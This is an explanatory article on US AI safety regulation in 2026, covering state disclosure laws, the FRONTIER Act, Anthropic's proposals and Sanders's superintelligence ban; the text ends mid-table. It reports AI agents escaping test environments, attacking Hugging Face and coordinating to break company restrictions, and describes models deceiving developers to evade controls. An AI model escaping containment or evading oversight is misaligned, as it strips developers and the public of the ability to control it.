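# Why US AI safety regulation has drawn criticism from the populist left, the populist right and the federal executive

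## What AI safety regulation means in the United States

AI safety regulation means legal rules intended to prevent large-scale harm from artificial intelligence. The harm might come from misuse, such as using an AI system to attack computer networks or design a biological weapon, or from a system that its developers can no longer control. In American politics the phrase mostly refers to duties on the few companies that build the most capable systems, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Separate bills usually cover children's chatbots and automated hiring.

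As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no general AI safety law. In mid-September no AI safety bill had enough support to move, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was still proposing principles for such a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The federal government relies instead on a voluntary process, set up by a June 2026 executive order, in which developers can share models with officials before release for a national security and cybersecurity check. In August the White House outlined the process to a handful of companies but did not publish the details. More than two dozen advocates from the left and the right asked for them, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy went to court, as LaCasse reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus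 through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026).

The United States has no federal AI safety statute, so critics target federal bills, the laws of a few states, and AI companies' own calls for regulation. Those calls complicate the politics because a company that asks for regulation invites suspicion that it expects to profit from it.

The critics fall into three groups. Two are populists, meaning politicians and activists who set ordinary people against a powerful elite, in this case the AI companies. The populist left is progressive, and its best-known voice on AI is Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont. The populist right is nationalist and conservative, and its leading figures on AI are Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Donald Trump. The third group is the administration, meaning Trump, the White House and the officials and advisers who speak for them.

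### The vocabulary of the bills

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Legislators need a more precise definition, so they usually set a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. This is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. California, New York and Illinois all use 10²⁶ operations. Computation is only a proxy for ability, so a developer that reaches the same ability with less computation can fall outside the rule. Many bills add a test of the developer's size, usually its revenue.

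Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI will cause mass death, very large damage or loss of human control. The three states define it more narrowly, as certain risks of death, serious injury or major property damage from a single incident. Superintelligence means AI that exceeds human ability across most or all cognitive tasks, though the definition varies between bills. It is distinct from "Super Intelligence", the administration's official name for all AI since September 2026.

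Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. A federal floor instead sets a national minimum and lets states set stricter rules. If Congress gave developers 15 days to report a serious incident and New York gave them 72 hours, a preemptive federal law would override the 72-hour deadline, while a federal floor would leave developers having to meet both.

In an independent audit, an outside body checks a developer's models and safety practices. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes its own regulation to its advantage, and both populist camps make this accusation. A data center moratorium is a temporary legal ban on building or expanding data centers, which house the computers that train and run AI. It would restrict the whole industry's physical growth, while most safety bills address the conduct of particular developers.

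### What three states already require

The state laws are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares them and shows that their main duties are similar. A large developer must publish a safety framework that covers its thresholds for catastrophic risk, how it reduces that risk, how it protects its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and how it decides on internal use and release. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a report that includes its risk assessments and any outside involvement in them. It must report serious safety incidents within 15 days in California, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger, and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Fines reach $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in the other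 two states. California and Illinois also protect employees who report dangers, and Illinois requires independent audits.

These are mainly disclosure laws. They require a company to describe its precautions and report accidents, but not to get a license before releasing a model. The Decoder noted that Anthropic backed all three before Amodei decided they were not enough and asked for mandatory outside testing, with a government agency able to block or withdraw a dangerous model. Governor Gavin Newsom has since signed two more California laws, according to LaCasse: SB 813, under which a state agency will designate outside organizations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors. Neither requires developers to build in a "kill switch" for shutting a model down, as SB 1047, a California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have done.

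### How a federal bill becomes law

A member of the House or the Senate introduces a bill, and it goes to a committee, where most bills get no further. If the committee takes it up, members amend the text and vote on it in a session called a markup. The majority party's leaders then largely decide whether the full chamber votes on it, so the Speaker of the House or the Senate majority leader can stop a bill by not scheduling that vote.

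The House passes a bill by simple majority, which is 218 votes if all 435 members take part. The Senate also passes bills by simple majority, but most bills first need 60 of the 100 senators to vote for cloture, which ends debate. Certain budget bills are exempt from the cloture requirement. In 2025, supporters of a ten-year halt to state AI laws tried to pass it in one of these bills, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Both chambers must pass the same text, which the president then signs or vetoes. Congress can override a veto only with two thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. A bill that Congress has not passed by the end of its two-year term expires, and its sponsors must reintroduce it in the next Congress. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

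In 2026 the Republicans led both chambers but had fewer than 60 senators, so nearly any AI bill needed votes from both parties. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate's Commerce Committee, told Roll Call in September that his committee was working on a possible markup, and that the question was whether the parties could agree. If the president opposes AI safety regulation, sponsors may also need enough Republicans willing to defy him. Opponents can block a bill at any of these stages.

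### From staff warnings to a national dispute

AI companies had been asking for federal rules for some time before most voters noticed. When Amodei called for mandatory testing in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted critics would say that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance, or that it was using frightening scenarios as marketing.

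Events over the summer made the subject harder to dismiss as marketing. PBS reported that OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. More than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on July 28. They asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, a more cautious request than asking for a slowdown. The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare, according to *AI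 labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026).

*A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), issued on September 3 by Bores, Gounardes and the three other lead sponsors of the three state laws, also called on the companies to negotiate a pacing agreement among themselves that outsiders could verify. The sponsors did not want the agreement to replace legislation, but they expected the technology to move faster than government could.

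On Sunday, September 6, Pachocki urged the industry to slow down. Two days later Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry. He specialized in pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* quoted him accusing both companies of racing toward self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He also said that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity to leave, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so the charge that such warnings are disguised advertising fits him less well than it might fit an executive.

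A September article in Fortune (2026) counted this as at least the fifth notable departure or mass statement by researchers over AI safety since 2023. This time, people still at the company agreed in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent and said that the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Nobody can check his personal estimate, but it supports Coxon's account as evidence of what senior staff believe.

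Washington began to respond within days. On September 9, OpenAI wrote to congressional offices urging them to pass "foundational" safety legislation. The next day Semafor reported, citing unnamed people close to the talks, that Cruz, Senate Majority Leader John Thune and the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill, in large part because of Coxon's resignation.

Then, on Saturday, September 12, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for a change of mind. Since roughly the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. And the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown how a group of AI systems could pursue a goal nobody had set them; Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group might take over the entire internet.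 The plan had three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can verify its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

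Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies take the time to make their models safe and that outsiders confirm they have done so, without halting training. He argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. After the essay, Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, asked for a national law that would require tests of frontier models and allow those that prove unsafe to be blocked.

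Musk wrote "Dario is right" the same day, and Altman said he agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and would also let in outside evaluators. The first objection came just as quickly from the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya, who read the essay as a case for ending open-source AI (models that anyone may download and alter) and concentrating power in Anthropic, as Berkowitz reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026).

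### A split reaction in Washington

Trump answered on September 13 that "very negative forces" were raising fears about things that would not happen, and the next day he called the danger a hoax in a series of social media posts. Republicans in Congress were divided. Thune said that guardrails on frontier models "make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina rejected the word "hoax" but wanted the industry to work out its own rules first, some of which Congress might then write into law. House Speaker Mike Johnson thought the warnings were overstated and said that companies that wanted to slow down were free to do so without the government telling them to.

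*Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (Sloan and Jalonick, 2026) reported that Democrats were pressing for a stronger response but had not united behind a bill either. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted independent testing and strong national rules. She opposed a light-touch approach, as well as preemption if the federal standard was too weak. Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own testing bill but did not get one before the midterm elections. On September 29, when Trump received AI executives at the White House, Johnson promised "steady hands" and no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

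Critics object to the companies' appeals for different reasons. Trump asked in a post why AI firms would want regulation that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy" (RTL Today, *'I am the hoax buster': Trump rejects AI danger warnings*, 2026). Karpf distrusted Amodei's plan for nearly the opposite reason, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026). He also asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, while Johnson thought it should.

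Critics disagree on whether the proposals do too little or too much, which makes a bill harder to pass. A sponsor who toughens a bill to satisfy Cantwell makes a veto more likely, but softening it for Trump risks losing the Democrats needed for cloture.

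## The main federal safety bills and the case for them

The FRONTIER Act is at the center of this bargaining. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July 2026 with two more members from each party. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as H.R. 9925, pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Several other proposals compete with it. The populist camps have their own bills, one from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar and one from Hawley and Blumenthal.

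### From a 269-page draft to a narrower bill

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a much larger discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The same six members released it in early June, days after Trump signed the executive order on voluntary reviews. The draft ran to 269 pages, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, and went well beyond frontier safety, with grants for AI-literacy courses and penalties for financial crimes committed with AI. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that it would also have required employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff in which AI was a substantial factor.

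Safety groups criticized the draft immediately. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called its preemption of state laws a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked its attention to catastrophic risk but thought it protected people too little to justify overriding the states. The consumer group Public Knowledge opposed it too. The tech industry group NetChoice supported the effort in general but objected to an "aggressive auditing regime" that might expose trade secrets.

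The sponsors spent seven weeks on revisions and then introduced only the parts that concern the Commerce Department. They narrowed the preemption clause to the catastrophic-risk subjects the bill regulates. That change answered Public Knowledge's main concern, and the group now backs the bill, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The sponsors also cut the deadline for reporting a serious incident from 15 days to 72 hours and added a type of incident in which a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls.

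Some changes made the text less strict. The June draft required every developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire a government-licensed verifier, while the July bill requires this only of much bigger companies and lets the others use an ordinary auditor. The July bill also narrows the definition of catastrophic risk to harm from a single incident and drops the draft's protections for whistleblowers.

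### Who has to do what

A frontier developer, in the bill, is any company that has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Fine-tuning and other later training count toward the total. Above that, the duties depend on money, which the bill measures over the previous 36 months and across a company's affiliates. Each tier keeps the duties of the tiers below it. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) works out as follows:

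| Tier | Size over 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly audit; report on risks from internal use every three months; register |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Undergo continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

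A company must meet both the spending and sales thresholds to move up a tier, so a laboratory that spends $3 billion before it has sold much stays in the lowest one. The official in charge may raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them.

Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in share prices does not count as damage. The model must also contribute to the harm by helping someone make or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, by escaping the control of its developer or user, or by carrying out a cyberattack or an act like murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

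The safety framework resembles the ones the three states already require. Each company would write its own, but federal regulations would set the minimum contents, and a company that departed from its own framework would be breaking the law.

The bill provides for two outside checks. A yearly audit checks whether the company follows its framework. A licensed verifier, which the bill calls an independent verification organization, also assesses whether the framework and the company's other precautions are good enough. A company that faithfully followed a weak framework would therefore pass the audit but could fail the verification.

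Under the bill, a model is "good enough" if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. The bill gives no formula for this comparison, but if a verifier simply multiplied probability by size, a 1 percent chance of a $500 billion disaster would weigh as much as $5 billion in benefits. A more useful model can therefore be allowed to carry more risk, and the result depends on probabilities that nobody can yet estimate with much confidence.

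An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the regulations, license the verifiers and receive the reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes this rulemaking power as "narrow", yet almost everything else in the bill depends on it, and the main regulations are due within 180 days. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a single line in the definitions creates the position. The bill specifies no budget for the office beyond fees to cover the cost of registration. The June draft, by contrast, authorized $100 million a year for three years for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the existing Commerce Department body it would have put in charge.

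Most violations carry a penalty of up to $1 million, and each day counts as a new violation. The US attorney general and any state attorney general who has signed up to receive the reports can sue to collect it. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish if they describe and justify the redactions.

### One developer's path through the bill

Suppose an invented company, Larkspur, has trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It has spent $2 billion and earned $20 million, so it belongs to the lowest tier. When it releases the model, it must publish a report on the intended uses, any restrictions and any assessments of catastrophic risk, but it does not need a safety framework.

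A year later Larkspur's revenue passes $50 million, which makes it a large developer. If the law has been in force for some time, Larkspur has 90 days to publish a framework, hire an auditor in which it has no financial interest, and register with the Commerce Department. Because Larkspur is a private company, it must name everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it.

The product then sells well, and Larkspur reaches $6 billion in revenue and $12 billion in spending over three years. It must now hire a licensed verifier and give it access to staff, systems and unredacted records. The verifier reports at least every six months, to Larkspur and the Under Secretary at the same time. If the verifier recommends fixes, Larkspur has 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier has 7 more days to judge whether the response is adequate. Larkspur must also publish a summary and a redacted copy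 of the verifier's report.

At nine one Monday morning, Larkspur's engineers discover that a model in internal use has escaped its test environment and is running on computers elsewhere. The bill treats loss of control as a critical safety incident even if nobody is harmed, so the report is due by nine on Thursday. If lives were at imminent risk, Larkspur would also have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. A report ten days late could cost it $10 million.

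Larkspur's verifier decides that its last favorable assessment no longer holds. It must report this within seven days. If it concludes that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The Secretary can then order Larkspur to stop using the model, or to stop developing it:

1. A provisional order takes effect at once and lasts up to 45 days. The Secretary normally has to give Larkspur a chance to fix the problem first, but can skip this if there is no time.
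2. Larkspur has 10 days to request a hearing, at which the Secretary must show adequate evidence. The decision is due within 30 days of the request.
3. A final order, which needs written findings, lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it on new findings.

The timetable is tight for the government. If Larkspur waits until the tenth day to request its hearing and the decision takes the full 30 days, the Secretary has five days left to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses, and cannot issue another provisional order on the same facts. Larkspur is also at a disadvantage, because it cannot challenge the provisional order in court until a final order exists, except on constitutional grounds. Defying an order carries a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who does so willfully risks up to ten years in prison.

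Under the same part of the bill, no federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk except through these orders.

### The sponsors' case

The sponsors of the safety bills believe that companies should not grade their own safety. They add that a serious incident may happen before lawmakers can respond through the ordinary process, which is why the FRONTIER Act provides for 72-hour reports and emergency orders as well as audits.

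A recent incident helped them make the second point. In *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Republican co-sponsor Erin Houchin of Indiana noted that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's test environment that week, and argued that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation "a four-alarm fire". He described the bill as imperfect but wanted something "that can actually pass this Congress", with more to follow.

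The Republican sponsors put more weight on how few companies the bill covers. Scott Franklin of Florida said it leaves startups alone and applies only to the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. Obernolte said its clear rules would help keep the United States ahead in AI. Trahan similarly promised that it would protect the public without slowing innovation. This aim is much more modest than controlling the pace of frontier AI development, and the July text does not limit how fast a company may advance in normal times.

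The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* argues that private verifiers have more expertise and capacity than government inspectors, and that competition gives them reason to do the work well. The Commerce Department would set the licensing standards and step in only when a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, said the technology moves too fast for fixed rules. He wants a competitive market of verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes", as quoted in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*.

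The bill provides only part of that accountability. A verifier could lose its license if a model it approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards. But it would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless its own willful misconduct caused death or serious injury, and the person suing would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence. The main check on verifiers is therefore the Under Secretary's willingness to revoke their licenses. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditing arm, would also report to Congress every year on whether the verifiers were still independent of the AI industry.

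### What the safety groups still want

By late July the tone had changed. In a release that Trahan's office compiled to show support for the FRONTIER Act, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Even in that release, several of those quoted named problems. Bullock wanted some flaws fixed. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute asked for clearer auditing provisions, and for state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI thought the bill was much better than the draft but said that important issues remained.

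ARI was less enthusiastic. In its statement, *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, it objected that the bill still preempted state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. The lack of a reporting channel is a weakness in a system that relies so heavily on what companies disclose, because an employee may know about something unwritten that a verifier could miss even after reading every record the developer shows it.

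In August, after the Hugging Face attack, Subramanyam also wanted the FRONTIER Act to cover containment, meaning measures that keep a model inside its test environment. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that Subramanyam was pressing for a markup in September.

On November 19 Trahan released a summary of an updated bill and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The revisions add evaluators whom the government assigns, corrective orders, and reports of near misses. Each addition corresponds to a weak point in the July text:

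- In July the developer chose its own verifier, which gives a verifier that wants the contract a reason to be lenient. A company has less influence over an evaluator that it did not pick.
- The July text obliged a developer to respond to recommended fixes but did not expressly oblige it to carry them out. The government's strongest tool was the emergency order, which requires an imminent catastrophic risk. A corrective order could deal with a problem well before that.
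- As *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong post, observed, three of the four kinds of reportable incident in July already required no actual harm. But if a model tried to escape and a safeguard stopped it, the developer could argue that it had never lost control and had nothing to report.

These changes move the bill toward the safety groups' position. They also give the government more direct power over developers. Some of the bill's conservative supporters had liked it for being light-touch, and it is now harder to describe that way.

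### Competing proposals

On the same day as Trahan's update, Democratic Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) presents it as a broad bill with support from both parties. A committee cannot mark up an outline, so the SAFE AI Act is a step behind the FRONTIER Act, and the current Congress has little time left.

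The Lieu-Moran bill, known as the "kill switch" bill, concerns the ability to shut a model down, which the FRONTIER Act mostly takes for granted. An emergency order to stop running a model achieves little if the company can no longer do so, for example because a copy has spread to other people's computers.

Anthropic's draft caused the sharpest dispute. The company had been circulating it privately in Congress until Politico published it on October 16. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that evaluators would need no license under the draft, and that the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary acts first and the courts review the decision afterward. That difference could matter more than anything else in the two texts when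 a model might do serious damage within days.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today, and that passing it could forestall stronger rules later. Anthropic seemed to him to have put its business interests ahead of its stated concern for safety. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

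Other critics were angry that the draft seemed to set an acceptable number of deaths. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) based its headline about 50 people on this complaint. This is a weaker objection to Anthropic in particular, because the FRONTIER Act also uses a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Hashim's point about making intervention harder also applies in part to the FRONTIER Act, since its emergency orders would replace any other federal power to act on the same ground.

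A month after the leak, Amodei outlined his own law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, as well as the outside testing and embedded evaluators he had called for earlier, and would let the government block risky training. Much of this overlaps with the FRONTIER Act, whose emergency orders could already halt development as well as release. His main addition is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger model to help build the next one, which would slow the recursive self-improvement that worries him. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a company could use a new model this way on the day it finished training, unless the Secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk.

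## Sanders and the populist left

The FRONTIER Act and Amodei's outline would both let a company build a more powerful model unless the government finds a reason to stop it. Senator Bernie Sanders would reverse that default. He believes a few billionaires are making decisions about work, democracy and possibly human survival that belong to everyone, and that a law requiring them to describe their own precautions leaves them in charge. "We cannot let a handful of Big Tech CEOs write their own rules," he said in September when he introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*.

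### Who gets to decide

The populist left argues that the people who bear the risks of AI have no say in the decisions that create them. A warehouse worker whose job a company automates has no vote on that company's board, and neither does anyone who would die if a model helped to start an epidemic. The owners have a vote and collect most of the gains. In *Sen. Sanders seeks Vermonters’ views on AI, robotics technology*, Sanders wrote that these owners cannot be allowed to "play God", and that in a democracy all Americans must decide which parts of the technology to keep and which to discard. Disclosure laws give the public more information about what a company is doing, but no power to refuse it.

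Representative Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus and wrote the bill with Sanders, makes a similar case. He calls cutting-edge AI "less regulated than the average food truck", which needs a permit before it can sell food. Letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry", he said in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). He wants Democrats to become "AI populists" who side with working people against the billionaires, according to *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence* (Dahlkamp and Brugger, 2026).

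Both men also point to the companies' record. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a September 3 press release from Sanders' office, notes that Meta and OpenAI said in 2025 that they would stop development if they could no longer operate the technology safely, and that Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. It also describes how, in July, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet, sent each other tens of thousands of messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to find out. The sponsors accused all three companies of taking no meaningful steps to honor their commitments. Nine days later Amodei made a real concession by committing Anthropic to letting in outside evaluators, though this fell short of a pause.

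Those two weeks are probably the best evidence against relying on self-reporting. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, so it doesn't apply to incidents the company hasn't noticed.

The complaint that companies write their own rules fits the disclosure laws of California and New York well, but it fits the FRONTIER Act less well because that act includes licensed verifiers and emergency orders. Even under the act, though, the government would have to justify stopping a model, whereas Sanders and Casar want the company to win approval first.

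### The data center moratorium

Sanders first took up AI mainly as a jobs issue. In October 2025 his office published a report warning that AI could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs, according to *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026). He was also already worried about humans losing control of AI. In *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, an opinion piece for The Guardian, he described "a very real fear" that a superintelligent AI could replace humans in controlling the planet.

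Sanders's first major AI bill of 2026 proposed a moratorium on AI data centers. He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced it on March 25, and the Senate sent his version, *S. 4214* (2026), to its Commerce Committee. During the moratorium, companies could not build or upgrade any site used to develop or run AI models at scale, or any site above 20 megawatts that has liquid cooling or a very dense power supply.

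The moratorium has no end date. Under the draft text, U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), it would last until Congress passed one or more laws that expressly lifted it and that ensured the following:

- The federal government reviews AI products and approves them before release.
- Workers share in the economic gains, with policies to prevent AI from displacing them.
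- New data centers do not raise electricity bills or harm the environment, receive no subsidies and create union jobs. The affected communities can turn them down.

The moratorium would change who benefits when Congress fails to act. Deadlock now benefits AI companies, because they can carry on without federal rules. Under the moratorium, deadlock would keep construction frozen, and the industry would have to ask Congress for a safety law.

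The bill's findings consist largely of the industry's own words. They quote Musk, Amodei, Bill Gates and others on how many jobs AI will replace, and give the net worth of the richest. They also cite Amazon's reported plans to replace at least 600,000 warehouse workers with robots. The findings then list executives who have called for a slowdown, though some of that support was conditional. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries would pause too, and Amodei had said much the same about other countries. The bill would not meet that condition, since it would bind the United States first.

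The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, said a moratorium would eliminate hundreds of thousands of well-paid jobs and billions in local tax revenue. It told the Washington Examiner that American data centers supported 4.7 million jobs in 2023 (*Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*). That figure covers all data centers, including those that store email and run websites. Existing sites could stay open under the bill, so it would mainly affect future construction.

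The bill is a weak tool against superintelligence because a company could still train its next model in the data centers it already has. The moratorium would slow the industry's growth and give Congress some leverage, but it would not stop any particular experiment. It has also drawn interest from the right, where Hawley has called for a moratorium himself.

### Half of every large AI company

In June, Sanders proposed that the public own half of each large AI company and hold the votes that come with those shares. He argued that AI companies built their models from millions of people's books, art, journalism, computer code and conversations, mostly without asking or paying them.

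The draft text of the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would give the public half of each company it covers through a tax paid in stock. A company with 200 million shares would issue 200 million new ones to the Treasury, so a founder who had owned 20 percent would then own 10 percent. If the company later issued more shares, it would owe the Treasury a matching number, which would keep the public's stake at half. The Treasury would receive the same proportion of every class of stock, so a founder could not keep control through special shares with extra votes.

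The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million in yearly receipts from AI. These include developers of models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, as well as data center operators, AI chip makers and manufacturers of advanced robots.

A seven-member commission would vote the shares and choose as many directors as its holding allowed. The president would appoint the members from lists that congressional leaders drew up, with no more than four from one party, and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. The directors could put worker welfare, public safety and the environment ahead of profit without breaching their duty to the company. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block most shareholder decisions but could not pass one alone. This matches the power "to block decisions that hurt our citizens" that Sanders promised in The New York Times.

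Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay every American more than $1,000 a year, according to Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026). If the fund were worth that much, the 5 percent yearly payout the bill allows would be $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of some 340 million people.

Sharing AI companies' wealth with the public met less resistance than giving the government control over them. Mollenkamp reported in *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* that OpenAI had itself suggested a public wealth fund in April, and that Trump said he would talk to AI companies about giving the public a share. Hawley was open to financing a fund with taxes on AI companies, but he disliked government ownership, which he said would combine "some of the worst people on earth". The industry group NetChoice compared a government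 stake to state control in China. One analyst whom Beecher Local quoted called the plan "nutty", and others predicted that companies would move abroad.

The plan is also in tension with Sanders's later call for a pause. The fund is worth $7 trillion only if investors expect AI companies to keep growing, and a government that sends out yearly checks from AI profits would have a reason not to slow the industry down. The text allows directors to put safety first, but voters might still object to losing the money. Another clause forbids the commission to coordinate the competitive conduct of rival companies, which might prevent it from using its votes to slow them all down together.

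### The bill of September 23

After the July breakout, Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, telling them to keep their word and pause. According to Common Dreams, he warned that he and his Senate colleagues would act if they did not. Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3 and introduced it on September 23.

The bill would permanently ban anyone from building or deploying superintelligence, which it defines as a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's examples of these are the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

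Less capable systems would face a pause rather than a ban. Work on advanced AI, meaning systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, would stop at once and stay paused until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, Stan reported, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit a plan before starting development and get final approval before public release. Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI, and said he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs.

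The department would have cabinet rank and a board of expert advisers. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders that the sponsors released with their announcement, assigns it to monitor frontier systems throughout their existence. The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown, and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

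The differences from the July text of the FRONTIER Act are large:

| | FRONTIER Act | Sanders-Casar bill |
|---|---|---|
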